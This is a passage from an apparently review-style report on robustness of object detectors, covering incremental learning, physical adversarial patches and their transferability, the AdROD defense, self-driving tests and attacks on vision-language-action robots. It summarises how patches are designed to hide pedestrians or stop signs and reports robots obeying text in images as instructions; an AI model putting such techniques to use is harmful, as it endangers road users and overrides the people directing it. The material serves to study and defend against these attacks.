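- Replay mixes stored images or features of old classes into the new training. Storing features takes less memory and is better for privacy.
- Model-based methods reserve some parameters for the old classes or add a separate branch for the new ones.
- Regularization discourages changes to parameters that matter for the old classes, or trains the new detector to reproduce the old detector's outputs.
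- Optimization-based methods change how training updates the parameters, so that learning a new class interferes less with the old ones.

The results on VOC show how severe forgetting is. In each test, a detector learned some of the 20 classes first and the rest later.

| Training method | 19 old classes | 1 new class | 10 old classes | 10 new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 classes together | 75.3 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
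| New classes only, no protection | 12.0 | 62.8 | 9.5 | 62.5 |
| ABR, a replay method | 71.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 |

Adding a single class without protection cut the average for the other 19 from 75.3 to 12.0. ABR came within about four points of training on all the classes together, and Liang and colleagues judge that methods have little room left to improve on this test.

The problem is far from solved when examples are scarce. On COCO, with 60 old classes and 20 new ones, the best score for the new classes was 4.5 with one example of each and 14.4 with ten. Developers with only a few pictures of the delivery robot are closer to this situation than to the VOC test.

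### Where the four challenges overlap

The two axes don't quite produce the four quadrants. If the axes were only whether the data changes and whether the target changes, one quadrant would be ordinary closed-set detection, where neither changes, and only three challenges would remain. The survey's formal conditions instead form two pairs.

Out-of-category and incremental learning share the same inequality, in which the class distribution in training differs from the one in use. They differ in whether training includes labels for the new classes. The delivery robot is the same in both cases, but in incremental learning the developers have collected and labeled pictures of it. This part of the framework therefore distinguishes between developers' responses more than between changes in the world.

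Liang and colleagues list ORE and OW-DETR in both quadrants because these systems flag unknown objects and later learn them as new classes. Researchers call this combined task open-world detection. A survey of it, *Open World Object Detection*, covers open-set recognition and incremental learning as related fields.

Fog and the tampered sign form the other pair, since both change the images. Liang and colleagues separate them by allowing the relation between images and labels to change in malicious data, which fits a backdoor attack that puts false labels into the training set. It doesn't fit the patched sign, which is still a stop sign, and their own open loss keeps the original labels. The important difference is that somebody designed the patch to defeat the detector. This is a good reason to keep the two challenges separate, because an attacker, unlike fog, can adapt to a defense, as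 the results for JPEG compression show.

The changes can also occur together, as when the delivery robot appears in fog. The survey's benchmarks mostly test one challenge at a time, so they can't show whether a method that works in fog still works on unfamiliar vehicles. *ODOV Benchmark the Open Domain Open Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) tests this kind of combination by training detectors on real photographs and then having them find new classes in images that may be cartoons or watercolors.

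## The open problems the surveys named and what later work has found

Wang and colleagues end the physical survey with two open problems: making attacks transfer to other models, and making them general enough for other objects and surroundings. They found only a few physical studies of either. Progress on these problems helps attackers first, but Wang and colleagues argue that stronger attacks also expose blind spots that defenders can repair.

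### Attacks on unfamiliar models

Wang and colleagues illustrate the transfer problem with a gas station whose surveillance cameras run different models. They think one pattern could mislead all the models because models with different designs and training data often behave alike, which suggests that they represent images in partly similar ways. They call the shared part of these representations an "invariant space". A pattern aimed at this space should transfer, but researchers don't yet understand neural networks well enough to find the space.

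One way around this is to design a pattern on several models at once and hope that a weakness they share also exists in other models. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a patch on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD. In digital tests on the COCO dataset, SSD scored 56.9 mAP with a plain gray patch, 37.5 with the best earlier patch and 32.1 with the new one. On VOC, the new patch beat the best earlier one by only 2.5 points.

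Results on a single unseen detector are weak evidence of transferability. Zhu and colleagues also present rebalancing the two detectors during design as a main contribution, but leaving it out raised SSD's score by only 0.1. They claim consistently high success in physical tests but show photographs without reporting success rates.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about where transfer fails. The researchers designed patches on YOLOv2 out of small areas of solid color, which survive better than fine detail when the camera is far away. The table shows digital results for one of these patches. A score of 100 means the detector found everyone it had found without a patch.

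| Detector | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used for the design) | 92.2 | 22.2 |
| YOLOv5n (smallest YOLOv5 tested) | 91.9 | 27.5 |
| YOLOv5x (largest YOLOv5 tested) | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 68.9 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 48.9 |

The patch transferred well to the small YOLOv5 but did little more than random noise to the large one.

Bagley and colleagues tested the patches physically by showing them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. This let them compare patches at the same distance and angle, which is hard to do with printed patches and live volunteers. Against YOLOv2, the new patches usually beat an earlier one at distances of 2 to 9 meters, though results were erratic. They described the physical results against unfamiliar detectors as "not good enough to be reported". The omission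 suggests that the patches transferred poorly, but without the figures it is impossible to say how poorly.

### Attacks on new objects and scenes

The generalization problem arises because real objects are too numerous and unpredictable for an attacker to prepare a separate pattern for each one. Rain, snow and fog also change how the objects look. Wang and colleagues suggest either strengthening the pattern's own features so that they capture the model's attention, or disrupting the features the model uses to recognize the object.

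Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, studied one cause of poor generalization. Researchers usually design patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide, in which people look large, but driving cameras record bigger images where pedestrians take up less space. The team padded some of the design images so that people filled less of the frame, and also changed the optimization objective.

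On seven collections of driving images, their patch designed on YOLO v2 completely hid at least one person from detection in an average of 47.7 percent of images, compared with 35.9 percent for an earlier method, T-SEA. The rate ranged from 37.6 to 58.8 percent between collections. These results are good evidence that a patch can work on new people and new streets. But the tests were digital, with software pasting the patch onto every person, so they leave out the effects of printing, lighting and movement.

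### What the detector survey asked for

Liang and colleagues propose a next step for each of their four challenges:

- For familiar objects in new conditions, they want tests on more kinds of detectors and images, including medical scans and text, instead of the same few collections.
- For unknown classes, they want detectors to use human knowledge, such as common sense and the context of a scene.
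- For malicious inputs, they want attacks tested in real surroundings, and lightweight defenses that adapt as attacks change.
- For incremental learning, they want detectors to learn a new class from a few examples, because labeling is slow and expensive.

They also want foundation models (large models, such as CLIP, that developers adapt to many tasks) to handle small regions of an image better. They suggest that a language model could make detectors more interpretable by describing in words why a detector chose a class. Finally, they want systems that combine abilities, such as adapting to new surroundings while learning unknown objects.

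The agenda is sensible but sets no measurable targets, so it is hard to tell when researchers have met any part of it. The 2026 ODOV benchmark addresses the calls for wider tests and combined abilities by testing new classes and new image styles together. The 2026 system AdROD offers much more detailed evidence on lightweight defenses.

### A defense that keeps changing the detector

An attacker who designs a patch on a particular detector relies on that detector staying the same. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, remove this advantage by creating new versions of the detector while the car is driving. For each version, a small network turns random numbers into changes to the detector's weights. If *W* is an original table of weights, the new table is

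*W′* = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables that the network generates. Generating only these small tables cuts the size of the network from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. The same random numbers determine how the software shuffles pixels within small blocks of the image, and each version of the detector has learned to read its own shuffled images.

In the continuous mode, ten versions examine every image. If they disagree strongly about whether an object is present, a patch may be hiding it, so the software keeps some low-confidence detections that it would normally discard. Against a patched stop sign, changing only the weights left an attack success rate of 61.3 percent and shuffling only the pixels left 49.8 percent, while doing both cut it to 19.5 percent.

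The next table compares the continuous mode with two older kinds of defense in digital tests. SAC finds a patch and blacks it out. The adversarially trained detector was trained on stop signs with patches. Each figure is the percentage of images in which the detector missed the object, mislabeled it or put the box in the wrong place.

| Object and patch | No defense | SAC | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD, continuous |
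|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv patch | 72.8 | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 12.4 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

SAC did well against the square patch, the shape it was built for, but had no effect on the stop-sign attack. Adversarial training worked on stop signs but was worse than no defense for people with square patches. AdROD trains only on clean images, which probably explains why its results vary less from one attack to another. AdROD reduced the score on clean images from 56.2 to 54.1 mAP.

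Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers in use. These attackers designed patches to work on average across sample versions of the detector, much as expectation over transformation designs them to work across viewing conditions. The success rate on stop signs rose from 19.5 to at most 25.7 percent. Patches designed on ten sample versions did worse than patches designed on two, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the greater difficulty of finding one patch that fools ten detectors. If so, an attacker with a better search method might still find one.

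The continuous mode is too slow to count as lightweight. On a small computer made for vehicles and robots, it processed 5.4 images per second, compared with about 67 for the undefended detector. The team therefore built an on-demand mode that runs the ordinary detector at nearly full speed and creates new versions only after a tracked object suddenly disappears for three images in a row. Under attack, this mode averaged 13.9 images per second. It can't help if the detector never detected the object, and neither mode deals with attacks that make a detector report something that isn't there.

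### Whether a fooled detector means a fooled car

Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that adversarial road signs posed little threat because a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works in one view may fail in the next. In response, Eykholt and colleagues developed sign attacks and tested them across different views. In 2023, Ningfei Wang and colleagues asked whether fooling the detector changes what the whole vehicle does. Their attack, SysAdv, accounts for how often a moving car's camera captures a sign at each size. Wu and colleagues explain that the earlier attack by Eykholt's team treated all sizes as equally likely.

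Wu and colleagues put a printed SysAdv patch on a real stop sign and drove a camera toward it from 20 meters away on a private road. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 meters. It succeeded in 78 percent of images between 12 and 8 meters, in all of them between 8 and 4 meters, and in 46 percent at closer range. With the AdROD defense, the patch succeeded in an average of 2.5 percent of images over the whole approach in continuous mode and 5.8 percent in on-demand mode.

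The results over the first 8 meters support Lu's argument. A car traveling at 20 km/h would take about 1.4 seconds to cover that distance, long enough to record 14 images at ten per second. If the car stored its detection of the sign, it would have time to react before the patch took effect.

Simulated driving tests are less reassuring. The simulated car began to stop once the detector found the sign in three images within a short period, including two in a row. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, the undefended car did worse as its speed rose. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of its stops even when the team adjusted the patch's brightness most of the way to match the surroundings. AdROD's continuous mode missed no stops, and its on-demand mode rarely missed one, and only at 40 km/h.

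Seeing a sign from many distances helps, but it did not protect the faster simulated car. Whether a car stops depends heavily on how its driving software combines evidence from successive images. The simulated car relied on one camera's detections to decide whether to stop, and it might well have stopped if the stop sign had also been on its map.

Another test used a vehicle driven at 20 km/h in a third-party security challenge. The attack succeeded in 72 to 76 percent of images without a defense and in 22 to 35 percent with AdROD. The defense was considerably weaker here than on the private road. Wu and colleagues ran their own detectors on recordings from this drive, so the results don't show how a commercial car's sign recognition would have responded. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack on lane-centering, a driver-assistance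 function in many car models. The attack imitates dirt on the road to mislead the function and make the vehicle steer to the left.

Cao and colleagues also object to how researchers score attacks. A patch may cause a detector to draw a box around only a pedestrian's upper body, or several small boxes instead of one. This lowers the mAP, but a car would probably still brake. Their measure counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches that person.

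This is a better test of danger to one pedestrian, but the measure counts a whole image as a success if any one person in it disappears. It can therefore give a higher figure than the usual success rate, which counts each person separately. With a patch designed on YOLO v3, the new measure averaged 56.0 percent on driving images, and the usual one averaged 52.9 percent. Cao and colleagues did not test whether a car would brake for a partial box.

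### Testing systems and protecting privacy

Wang and colleagues see two beneficial uses for physical adversarial examples. The first is to test a system before deployment. Testers may learn more from an attack that looks natural or works on many objects than from the strongest one. For expensive tests, such as those for self-driving cars, Wang and colleagues suggest placing the adversarial patterns in simulated 3D surroundings.

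AdROD's tests show why the choice of patterns matters. A tester who tried only square patches on people would have approved SAC and missed its failure on stop signs. Simulation also has limits. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 500 papers on AI systems that act in the physical world. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, they warn that safety results from simulators often don't hold outside the laboratory. Rare accidents are especially hard to simulate, and studying them by deliberately endangering people would be unethical and illegal.

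The second proposed use is protecting privacy. Specially designed sounds could stop an eavesdropping device from transcribing a conversation, and patterned clothing could hide people from malicious surveillance cameras. But the same clothing could also hide people from legitimate monitoring, such as airport security cameras. Wang and colleagues respond only that good uses lead to good results and evil uses to evil ones, which gives no way to allow the good uses while preventing the evil ones.

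Adversarial patches may also endanger the people who wear them. Bagley and colleagues point out that a self-driving car could fail to detect a pedestrian wearing one. This could happen to someone who wore a shirt with a patch to avoid shop cameras and then crossed the road.

For now, the privacy benefit is doubtful. People rarely know which model a surveillance camera uses, so the clothing would have to work on detectors it wasn't designed for, and Bagley and colleagues' physical results on such detectors were poor. Even against the detector they were designed for, the patches failed in most tests in which real people turned or changed position. Better transferability would make the clothing more useful for privacy, but also more useful to criminals and more dangerous near traffic.

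### Several sensors, and robots that follow instructions

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found little evidence for relying on lidar to detect a pedestrian whom a patch hides from the camera. Sixteen of the studies propose combining sensors as a defense, but they don't show by experiment that this would stop the attacks they describe. Only six of the 48 study attacks on the step that combines the sensors' data, while 41 study attacks on the sensors' input. Most of the 48 use simulations or existing datasets instead of physical tests.

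Attacks on combined sensors exist. Gupta and Passerone describe one that keeps false lidar data consistent with the camera image, so that comparing the two reveals nothing wrong. Its designers tested it on models that combine the sensors in several ways. Another attack uses a single patch to hide pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared cameras. Khan and colleagues simulated a combined attack on a camera and lidar that created false objects, a kind of attack AdROD does not cover.

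The physical survey's workflow can accommodate such attacks, but the pattern now has to remain effective after every sensor re-samples it. The detector survey's agenda fits less well because it does not mention combining sensors. Its call for realistic attack tests still applies, and Khan and colleagues call for much the same.

Vision-language-action models are a bigger change because they turn camera images and plain-language instructions into a robot's movements. Li and colleagues report experiments in which attacks on a robot's vision carried through to its actions. In one, small changes to a few important objects led the model to choose actions that were possible but wrong. In other work, models treated text in an image as an instruction. A model could read such text perfectly and still act wrongly, so mAP would not reveal the problem.

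Some remedies are familiar. One team retrained a robot's vision component on adversarial images, and another edits the parts of an image most likely to mislead the model. But Li and colleagues find that weaknesses discovered in one type of robot often don't transfer to another, and that safety measures often suit only one robot or task. A defense's success on a robot arm is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a delivery robot.

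Defenses against backdoors remain a particular gap. The detector survey covered none, and Li and colleagues found only one for robot control that researchers had tested on anything beyond Atari games. Incremental learning also becomes a safety problem when a robot keeps learning after deployment, because learning a new task could make it forget a safety rule.
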